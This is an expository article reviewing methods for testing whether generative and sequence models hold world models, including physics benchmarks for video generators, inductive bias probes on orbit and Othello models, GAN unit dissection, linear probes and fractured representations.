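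A score of 0.42 is hard to judge without a baseline. A generator that ignored the balls' heights and always made them land together would score 0.67 on the example above and a perfect 1 on the sliding blocks. Guessing would get half of the projectile comparisons right. Simple rules like these should appear next to the models' scores, as the typical apartments did in Blueprint-Bench. The task may also have been harder because the researchers erased strings and release mechanisms from the starting frames, so a generator may have had to rely on the written prompt for part of the set-up.

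Four vision-language models were tested on spotting violations in videos. The best was right 67% of the time and most were close to chance, which is a good reason not to use such a model as the only judge of a physics test.

In other recent tests, models also handled some kinds of physics better than others. *PVBench* (2026) evaluated six video models, including Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, and found them better at keeping objects' geometry and general motion consistent than at following conservation laws or rendering changes in materials. This resembles the division between coarse and exact rules in the shadow task.

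*Apple-π* (2026) found that models did better when a scene involved one law than when the result of one law became the starting point for another, as when a ball's speed at the end of a fall determines what happens in the collision that follows. The models also did better on simulated scenes than on real ones. Kang and colleagues' models had managed some sequences of events, but the scenes used plain shapes and the training data was made for the purpose.

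*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight models on 40 tasks and found that their videos were often consistent from frame to frame without passing the physical tests. Some videos can't be measured, for example because an object leaves the frame, and the paper reports these separately from failures. This is good practice, but the number of unmeasurable videos also matters, as the number of invalid images did in Han and colleagues' tasks. If a model's failures are mostly unmeasurable, its score on the remaining videos will be too high.

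The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws. This summary is reasonable, but a model could follow a law closely without enforcing it, so the size of its errors still matters.

*Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives a more favourable description, saying that Veo 3 can generate a basketball that bounces down stairs, respecting gravity, conserving momentum and deforming realistically when it lands. This is an impression of an example, not a measurement, and the ball's own momentum should change at every bounce anyway. A tester could measure how far the ball falls to each step and how high it rises afterwards. If the steps are alike and the ball isn't spinning much, it should rebound to about the same fraction of the height it fell each time.

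## Seeing which rule a model carries into a new task

Two models can predict a planet's next position equally well using different rules. One fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues the curve, following Johannes Kepler's description of orbits. The other calculates the planet's motion from the gravitational pull on it, as Isaac Newton did. Testing them on more orbits can't show which model uses which rule, because both rules produce the same orbits.

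Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, managed to train both kinds. Their transformers predicted simulated orbits around a fixed sun, and the number of past positions that each model could use varied. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian rule:

next position ≈ current position + last step + acceleration × (time step)²

Models limited to two positions represented the force almost exactly (*R*² of about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues measured this by reading the models' internal activations, a method the next section covers. The models with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so a tester who picked the most accurate model would have picked one that fits curves.

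A tester can give a model a new task and see which rule it extends. If the task is to report the force on a planet, a model that uses Newton's laws already has most of the answer, while one that only fits curves has much more to learn.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* turns this idea into a procedure called an inductive bias probe. (Unlike the probes mentioned so far, it doesn't read a property from the activations.) A simple case is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. The test has six steps:

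1. Train a model to predict the next move in many such sequences, without giving it the positions.
2. Write down the hidden state that each sequence leads to, which here is the position.
3. Invent a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences.
5. Have this copy label sequences it hasn't seen.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new random labels, for 100 tasks in total.

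A model that extrapolates from the position will give R and RRL the same label in every task. Two scores measure this, one for respecting states (R-IB) and one for distinguishing them (D-IB):

R-IB = *p*(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − *p*(same answer | different states)

Suppose R and RRL get the same answer in 60 of 100 tasks, and R and RR get the same answer in 90. The raw score is 0.60 for the first pair and 0.10 for the second, which suggests that the model relies on the last move rather than the position. Because the labels are random, even a perfect model would give R and RR the same answer about half the time, so the published scores use a scale on which 1 is perfect. Both scores are needed, because a model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and one that answers at random has a nearly perfect D-IB.

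Planets need a more general version, because their positions and speeds vary continuously and two orbits will almost never be in exactly the same state. This version measures how well the answer to one input predicts the answer to another across all the tasks:

predictability(*x*₁, *x*₂) = − min over *h* of the average loss between *h*(answer to *x*₁) and the answer to *x*₂

Here *h* is any function from a set that the tester chooses. In the orbit experiment, *h* left the answer unchanged and the loss was the squared difference, so the formula simply measured how close the two answers were. The tester then does the same calculation for an oracle, a model that receives the true state, and groups the pairs by the oracle's result:

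IB(*a*, *b*) = average predictability of pairs for which the oracle's predictability is between *a* and *b*

If the model extrapolates from the same state as the oracle, the two should agree in every group.

### Accurate orbits, poor forces

The orbit experiment used a transformer with 109 million parameters and 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received only positions, and its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999. That score is weak evidence on its own, because assuming that each planet stays where it is would give about 0.998. But the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's at one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps, so it had clearly learned to predict orbits.

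The model did badly on the probe, where the new tasks were simple functions of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Copies of the model fine-tuned on these tasks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true force vectors. Its predictions for the remaining positions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is:

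*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions, and none was correct. One was cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found the true law every time for the oracle.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* takes this as a sign that the model applies different laws to different samples. I think it's more likely that the formulas changed because the search was fitting noise, since all five samples were random draws from the same fine-tuned model's predictions on one test set. The predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but this doesn't show that the model computed the cosines in those formulas.

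Another problem with the comparison is that the oracle received the masses directly. The force depends on the planet's mass, *m*₁, but *m*₁ can't be inferred from the positions because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the model two true values from each test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the bodies' movements. This model failed too, and symbolic regression on its predictions gave *m*₁ / exp(*r*), so missing information about mass can't explain the whole failure.

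To test whether large language models would do better, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet in each of five systems, with 10 of the 450 force values filled in. The prompt called these values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

The published example shows the calculation the task required. At position (−26.06, −7.01), the outcome was 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so an inverse-square law predicts 0.0212 / 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. All three language models can state Newton's law when asked, so at least part of their difficulty was recognising that it applied. However, this was a small test of models from 2025, and it used prompts instead of fine-tuning.

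### Does fine-tuning erase what it is meant to reveal?

Fine-tuning changes the model, so a poor result may reflect damage done during the test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, after rerunning the orbit experiment. They trained a linear readout to predict the force from the model's activations, without changing the model. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, its predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Speed and distance had become harder to read from the parts of the network that changed most, while mass had not.

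This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide information that a model had. However, the original model had trained on stars with a wide range of masses, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass as the Sun. As Internò and colleagues point out, such narrow data does little to make the model preserve a general rule. That criticism applies to the force vectors for our solar system, but not to the search for a force law, which used thousands of systems with different stars.

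The readout doesn't show that the original model was Newtonian, either. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.83, and Liu and colleagues could read the force with an *R*² of about 0.9 even from their curve fitters. The setups differ, but a model that follows a Keplerian rule can clearly still contain approximate information about force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also argues, more basically, that a property can be readable from a model without guiding how the model learns a new task.

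Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to predict simulated supernovae but did so badly. A linear readout of the energy from the unchanged networks had an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, evidently by teaching the networks the new task. A tester who saw only the fine-tuned result could have credited it to the original training.

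### Why the orbit model may have failed

Liu and colleagues attribute the original failure to the way the orbit model received coordinates. Each coordinate was given as a token for one of 7,000 bins along its axis, rather than as a number, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the best linear readout recovered a bin's coordinate from its token with an *R*² of only 0.86. The axis runs from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the typical error was about 11 times that distance.

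The model must have had more precise information in some other form, or it couldn't have predicted orbits so well. But a force law depends on distances, which are hard to learn from such a disorganised map. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that learning an equally good map with twice as many bins took about 2.2 times as much data. Using plain coordinates removed the problem, though the model needed noisy training inputs to keep its errors from building up. Even then, it became Newtonian only when it could use very few past positions. More training of the same kind might therefore have only made it better at fitting curves.

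In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) report a partial replication with 100,000 orbits instead of 10 million. They fine-tuned each model on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. A model similar to the original averaged 0.337, about what a constant error of 70 degrees would give. The failure is striking because the force always points from the planet to its star, so a model can find the direction without knowing the masses or the law of gravity. This result fits the explanation that the model represented positions awkwardly.

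Giving the model positions relative to the star, and training it to predict how its own representation of each body would change, raised the average to 0.544. That comparison used only one pretraining run, so it is tentative. Once again, the model in the study that predicted future orbits most accurately was not the best at the new task. Its squared error on future orbits was less than half that of the model that did best on force directions.

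### Boards with the same legal moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also applied the probe to walks along a line and to Othello, a game where two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. The hidden state in Othello is the whole board. The researchers compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same architecture and fine-tuning. The table shows the results for a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time.

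| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on walks clearly helped the LSTM. On Othello, training lowered D-IB for all five architectures tested, so the trained models were more likely to treat different boards alike. Yet at least 99% of their top predictions were legal moves.

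The researchers suspected that the models were grouping boards by which moves were legal, since that is all a model needs to predict a legal move. To test this, they split the pairs of different boards by whether their legal moves were the same. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, and the other models showed the same pattern. Legal moves can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer still often confused boards whose legal moves differed.

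The paper also claims that models with better probe scores do better on useful new tasks, such as working out which player has more discs. Its evidence is the correlation between accuracy on each of three such tasks and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), reported without signs as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Recalculating these correlations from the published scores gives almost the same sizes, but all three are negative, so models with higher ratios did worse. One reason is that random answers give a high ratio. An untrained network with an R-IB of 0.23 and a D-IB of 0.99 has a ratio of about 23, far above any other model's.

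The conflict is clearest in the transformer. Training on Othello raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% at identifying which player had more discs, but didn't improve its probe scores. The probe labels each board at random, whereas in a real task similar boards often have similar answers, so a model can score poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board.

### Taxi directions without a coherent map

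An earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), avoided fine-tuning by comparing the continuations that a model allows after different sequences. It begins with an example of why checking whether the next move is legal isn't enough. Players drop discs into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A model that chooses columns at random will pick a legal one in over 99% of positions, even though it doesn't keep track of the discs.

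The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave the starting point and destination, followed by directions such as north or east. One model trained on the shortest routes, one on slightly altered shortest routes and one on random walks through the streets. All three nearly always chose a legal next turn, and the model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

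The hidden state is the current intersection and the destination. Two metrics test whether a model tracks this state. For sequence compression, the tester takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The pair scores 1 if the tester finds no difference and 0 otherwise.

Sequence distinction uses two routes that lead to different states. The tester finds the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other, then calculates:

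recall = true differences that the model reproduces / all true differences

precision = differences in the model that are real / all differences in the model

In both tests, the model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

Vafa and colleagues also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, and the model then had to find another way to the destination.

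| Result | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

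The shortest routes averaged about 38 turns, judging by the size of the dataset. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of such routes would include at least one. The model failed on 31%, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail.

The random-walk model performed far better, but it also had 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million and trained on about 30 times as many routes. The third model was just as large and trained on 31 million altered shortest routes, about ten times as many routes as the smallest model, but its compression score was 0.05 and its distinction recall was 0.24. So size and a moderate increase in data weren't enough, and the variety of the random walks probably mattered.

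The random-walk model was better than its compression score of 0.50 suggests. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and failed the pair if there was even one mismatch. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of a mismatch, about half of the pairs would fail.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when a direction was otherwise impossible to follow. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes until the same share was wrong. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone don't explain the model's map. However, these maps used random pairs of start and end points, on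 which about 20% of the model's routes were invalid, compared with 1% in the test without detours.

The kind of training data made a similar difference in Othello. A model trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00, while one trained on synthetic games had 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic model completed 97%. Good players reach only a small share of the possible boards, just as shortest routes cover only some of the ways through a city.

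The researchers tested general language models with puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21 because it often accepted a new statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set with the same meaning. According to the paper's text, no model scored above 0.40 for compression, but its table lists Qwen 1.5 (110B) at 0.53. All of these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

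### Choosing the state, the examples and the comparisons

The input has to determine the state. A tester who gives a model only planetary positions shouldn't expect it to work out the mass of a small planet. It also helps to define a simpler state that would be enough for the training task, such as the set of legal moves, and to compare pairs of inputs that differ in one state but not the other.

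The number of adaptation examples can change the result a great deal. These are the trained transformer's scores on Othello:

| Labelled examples | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

With 10 examples, the model tended to give every board the same answer. With 500, it separated different boards better but was less consistent when two sequences led to the same board. A tester could therefore make the model look better by using fewer examples and reporting only R-IB, or by using more and reporting only D-IB. It is better to choose several example counts in advance and report both scores for each.

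An untrained copy of the model shows how much can be learned from the adaptation examples alone. An oracle shows whether the task is possible, but its success may mislead if it receives information that the model's input doesn't contain. For the planets, a fairer oracle would have to estimate the masses from the positions. The tester should also include a version that trains only the output layer on the new task. In the orbit rerun by Internò and colleagues, this version reached a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.05 for full fine-tuning and 0.91 for the unchanged model with a linear readout. A large gap between these versions is a sign that the result depends on how the tester adapted the model.

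## Looking for hidden structure inside the network

Someone with access to a model's weights can avoid the side effects of fine-tuning by leaving the weights unchanged and examining the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. These may contain information that never appears in the output.

### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, examined GANs that generate scenes such as churches, kitchens and bedrooms. Each generator turns a random vector *z* into a picture through a series of layers. Cutting the series after one layer gives two parts:

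*r* = *h*(*z*), then picture = *f*(*r*)

Here *r* is a stack of small grids, one for each unit in the layer. Each grid holds its unit's activation at every position in the scene. If the picture contains a tree, *r* must hold that information, because the remaining layers generate the tree from *r* alone. Bau and colleagues therefore asked how *r* encodes the tree, and whether a few units are responsible for it.

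To find candidates, they enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the picture and marked the positions where the activation was above a threshold. They compared these with the output of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with an object class. The measure of agreement is intersection over union:

IoU = average area marked by both / average area marked by either

Suppose a unit is active over 4,000 pixels, trees cover 5,000 pixels, and the two areas share 3,000. Together they cover 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000/6,000, or 0.5. Real values were lower. For example, one unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a match if its IoU was at least 0.05 and its pixel accuracy was above 0.75, so some "tree units" may match trees only loosely.

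The automatic labels mostly agreed with human judgement. People gave a consistent name to 201 of 512 units in a living-room generator. The method confidently labelled 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of those labels. The generators had learned these units without any object labels in their training data. Most object units were in the middle layers, while units in the late layers matched materials, edges and colours.

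### Switching units on and off

A unit that is active wherever there are trees might still have no part in drawing them. Bau and colleagues tested this by forcing sets of units to zero or to a high value, which they took from the units' average activation where the object is present. The average causal effect is the difference between the results:

ACE = average presence of the object with the units on − average presence with the units off

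They divide this difference by the share of the area the object normally covers, so that rare and common objects can be compared. If doors normally cover 2% of the tested area, but cover 5% with the units forced on and 1% with them forced off, the normalised effect is (5 − 1) / 2 = 2.

An object usually depends on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Instead of trying them all, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly to force it, and used gradient descent to minimise:

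loss = −ACE + *λ* × (size of the weight vector)

The constant *λ* sets the penalty for using more units. They then kept the 20 units with the largest weights.

An intervention like this needs a control, because any change to the activations might damage the picture. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units that people had linked to visual defects, the Fréchet inception distance improved from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, they switched off 20 random units, which left the distance at 43.17.

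Some objects were harder to remove than others. Switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms, but only made the tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues remark that building codes require bedroom windows and that the GAN seems to have learned this pattern. If so, it could have learned it just from how often bedrooms in the training pictures had windows.

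### Where a door will appear

In the door experiment, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at one position in a picture of a church. On a building, this could produce a door whose size, orientation, material and style suited the building. It worked particularly well where there was already a window or bricks. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree, and most positions didn't respond at all. Sometimes the change enlarged an existing door instead of adding a new one.

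*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the work, reports that the same change at layer 4 had a larger effect on later layers near a building than near trees or sky, and that the changes grew until layer 12. The later layers evidently combine the door signal with its surroundings. How they suppress an unsuitable door remained unclear.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the insertion at every position in layer 4's 8 by 8 grid for 10,000 random pictures, a total of 640,000 insertions. This time they chose the 20 units by their IoU with doors instead of searching for the largest causal effect. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially over a window, and almost impossible to add to trees or sky. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a few selected pictures or on one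 way of choosing units.

These results are good evidence that the generator learned a rule about context. However, "doors go on walls, often where there is already an opening" is a surface regularity that a model could learn from photographs without representing that people walk through doors. The generator's success at adding doors where there were windows doesn't show whether it represents this use, because a door may look right in place of an upper-floor window even if nobody could walk through it. Both experiments sorted the results by what was already at the position, such as a window or a tree, not by height.

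### A proposed test of height against access

The following is a proposal, not a published experiment. It separates being low on the building from being reachable on foot, which usually go together in photographs, as in the constructed door example.

1. Generate several thousand pictures of churches and choose positions on walls that have no door.
2. Ask people to label each position as low or high, and as reachable or unreachable. A wall that rises out of water is low but unreachable, while the top of a flight of steps is high but reachable.
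3. Match the four groups for wall material and for the presence of a window.
4. Force on the same 20 door units at every position, and 20 random units as a control.
5. Compare how often a new door appears in each group.

These invented results show what each rule would look like:

| Position | New doors if height matters most | New doors if access matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Low, reachable | 40% | 40% |
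| Low, unreachable | 36% | 12% |
| High, reachable | 12% | 36% |
| High, unreachable | 8% | 8% |

In the middle column, low positions average 38% and high ones 10%, a difference of 28 points, while access makes a difference of only 4 points. In the right-hand column, the two effects are reversed.

A grid of 8 by 8 positions allows only eight heights, so the tester might need a later layer with a finer grid. The tester should also measure height from the base of the building, not the bottom of the picture. The unusual groups will be small, since few churches stand in water. The tester could make more cases by turning on units for water or stairs, but would have to check that this left the wall unchanged.

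Even a large effect of access would exclude only the rule that height alone determines where doors go. It wouldn't establish that the generator represents what doors are for, because the rule about steps from the constructed example could produce the same effect.

### The wall behind the tree

The 2020 follow-up also removed trees from generated pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 most tree-specific units reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Where a tree disappeared, the generator drew walls and windows that hadn't been visible in the original picture. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator computes more than it needs for the final picture, and that its model of the scene goes beyond "a flat summarization of visible pixel patterns".

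This result is relevant to hidden structure because the tree had blocked the wall from view. However, the intervention took place at layer 4, so the remaining layers could have filled the gap with whatever suited the surrounding building, much as photo-editing software fills a hole. In that case, the network would have represented the wall only after the tree was removed.

A tester could distinguish these explanations without removing anything. One probe would use the original activations at the tree's position to predict whether removing the tree will reveal a window there. A second probe would make the same prediction from the activations around the tree. If the first probe did no better than the second, there would be little reason to think the generator had already represented the window. Large trees would be the best test cases, because the edges of a small one may reveal what is behind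 it.

### Reading depth from flat pictures

To train a probe for depth, a tester runs many pictures through a network, records the activations at each position, and pairs them with the correct depths. A linear probe then fits a weighted sum:

estimated depth = *w* · activations + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The tester fits both on some of the pictures and scores the probe on the rest.

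Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, applied linear probes to Stable Diffusion, which had trained on flat images without depth measurements. The probes could read depth from the model's activations and separate the main object from the background. This information appeared early in the denoising, when a person would still have trouble recognising anything in the image. Chen and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe gave a different reading, then let the model finish the picture. The scene changed to match, so the model was using the information.

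The probe's training depths came from another network, which estimates depth from a single photograph. The probe therefore recovered that network's estimates, not measured distances. Any visual cue that misled that network could also have affected the probe's training.

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Stable Diffusion Know about the 3D Scene?*, probed for relations between parts of real photographs. They used a linear classifier to predict how two regions were related from their features, for example whether one object supports the other, whether one region is the other's shadow, or whether two visible pieces belong to the same object with something else in front. Stable Diffusion's features worked well for support, shadow and depth, but less well for occlusion, which is the relation that matters for a chair leg behind a table.

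The probe's success with shadows is compatible with the wrong shadows that Han and colleagues saw in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, because a model could have features good enough to match objects with their shadows and still draw shadows badly. The probe worked with photographs where the shadows were already correct, whereas the generator has to draw them. The two results also come from different versions of Stable Diffusion.

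### Did the model work it out, or did the probe?

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggest checking this with a task that the network has no reason to have learned. In their language experiments, the real task was to identify a word's part of speech. For the control, each word received a random label, which stayed the same every time the word occurred. A probe can do well on this only by memorising the labels. The measure is:

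selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In a hypothetical example, a linear probe scores 90% on the real task and 50% on the control, so its selectivity is 40 points. A larger probe scores 93% and 85%, so its selectivity is 8 points. The linear probe is better evidence about the network, even though the larger one scores higher on the real task. For a depth probe, a tester could create the control by assigning a random depth to each type of object. It is also worth running the probe on the raw pixels and on an untrained copy of the network.

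A control task of this kind won't catch every problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports probes of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, after fine-tuning on arithmetic. A linear probe could read the last digit of each number in a sum, but the last digit of the answer was nearly absent. For 47 + 38, it might find the 7 and the 8 but not the 5. The missing digit is:

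last digit of the answer = (*a* + *b*) mod 10

A more flexible probe could have read the 7 and the 8 and done the addition itself. The tester would then credit the model with a calculation the probe did. Low accuracy on random labels wouldn't rule this out, because adding two digits is much easier than memorising thousands of labels.

Even information that a linear probe can read may not affect the output, as in the leg-counting experiment. It may be a by-product of something else the network computes, or the later layers may not use it. A network that detects how texture gets finer with distance will contain information about depth whether or not its task requires depth.

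Removing units from a classifier can show which information it uses. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues tested how well a network could tell ski resorts from other scenes. Removing the four most important units, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would score 50%. Removing the 20 most important lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 types of scene hardly changed. The network therefore relied on those units to recognize ski resorts, but relying on snow and mountains could itself be a shortcut. A snowy village without a ski lift would be a useful conflict case.

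### The board inside Othello-GPT

Board games are convenient for probing because the tester knows the exact hidden state. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone, without giving it the board or the rules. A nonlinear probe could still read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when the network was untrained.

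They then changed the activations to flip the colour of a disc in the probe's output, and checked which moves the model predicted. The predictions mostly fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could have reached it. This showed that the model used the board information to predict moves.

Linear probes had performed poorly, so the nonlinear probe might have been computing part of the answer itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe worked well when it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A probe can therefore fail because the tester's labels don't match the way the model represents the same state.

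A later analysis, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), examines how the model works out the board. It describes many separate rules for particular squares, whereas a person would write one rule for flipping discs and apply it everywhere. For example, one neuron might respond when a certain square has just been played and certain neighbours are occupied, then mark some of the discs between them as flipped.

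The two findings are compatible, because Othello-GPT can have a usable representation of the board and still calculate it with a patchwork of local rules. These rules might also help explain why Othello models often treated different boards alike in the inductive bias probe, though nobody has shown this. A tester could look for arrangements of discs that were rare in training around one square but common around another. A general rule would work equally well around both squares, while a collection of local rules might fail around the first.

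### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to produce such patchworks, which they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity through several separate mechanisms, and entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

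Their main evidence is a comparison of two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network can draw only that picture, one pixel at a time:

(*x*, *y*, distance from the centre) → (hue, saturation, brightness)

Running a network on every pixel also produces a picture of each neuron's activation, which makes the neuron's contribution easy to see. One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered network without changing its output. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

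The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their neurons behave very differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, while in the trained network it appears only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing individual weights distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues selected examples that they considered favourable to each network but still representative, and published the complete set.

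One objection is that Kumar and colleagues may have looked at the wrong features. A network can spread a feature over many neurons, so individual neurons look disorganised even though a suitable combination of them would be simple. The researchers tested some combinations and also changed all the weights together in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one didn't. This answers the objection well, because random weight changes don't depend on which combination of neurons the tester looks at.

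It is less clear what the skulls imply about larger models. The trained network only had to reproduce one picture and was trained on every pixel of it, so its task did not reward a shared rule for the two sides. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, kept choosing networks whose offspring looked interesting, which favours networks that change in coherent ways. A large model trains on varied data, where a shared rule may be more useful.

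Kumar and colleagues do give an example from a language model, but it is old and small. In three out of three trials each, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They accept that such mistakes may disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture could remain inside the network. If so, ordinary tests on outputs can't refute the hypothesis. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) expresses the same idea in causal terms, saying that two representations can match on everything a tester observes but respond differently to an intervention.

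### Can training produce a tidier network?

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues agree that gradient descent usually gives a fractured result, but they found that the result depends on the network's depth and wiring. When they kept Picbreeder's sparse wiring and retrained the other weights, some of the internal patterns became symmetric. They also started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns more regular. Other ways of pruning to the same size didn't have this effect.

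To measure the difference, they changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object:

score = weights that can change without losing the object / all non-zero weights

The other pruning methods scored zero on all three test pictures, while the new one always scored above zero. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture. However, a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes the test, so a network could score well by being insensitive to small changes, without a separate control for the mouth or the eyes. The result will also depend on how large a change the tester makes.

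Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. (Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull paper.) They added an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the main network's activation patterns and tries to rebuild them. The main network pays a penalty when this fails:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × reconstruction error

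Regular patterns are easier to compress, so they incur a smaller penalty. As expected, networks trained with this penalty to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular activations.

The better evidence comes from division modulo 97, a standard task on which transformers often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With the autoencoder and weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), a transformer typically reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. This compares the median runs out of eight and excludes the extra work of training the autoencoder. Gradient descent can evidently find a general solution in fewer steps when training also encourages regular activations.

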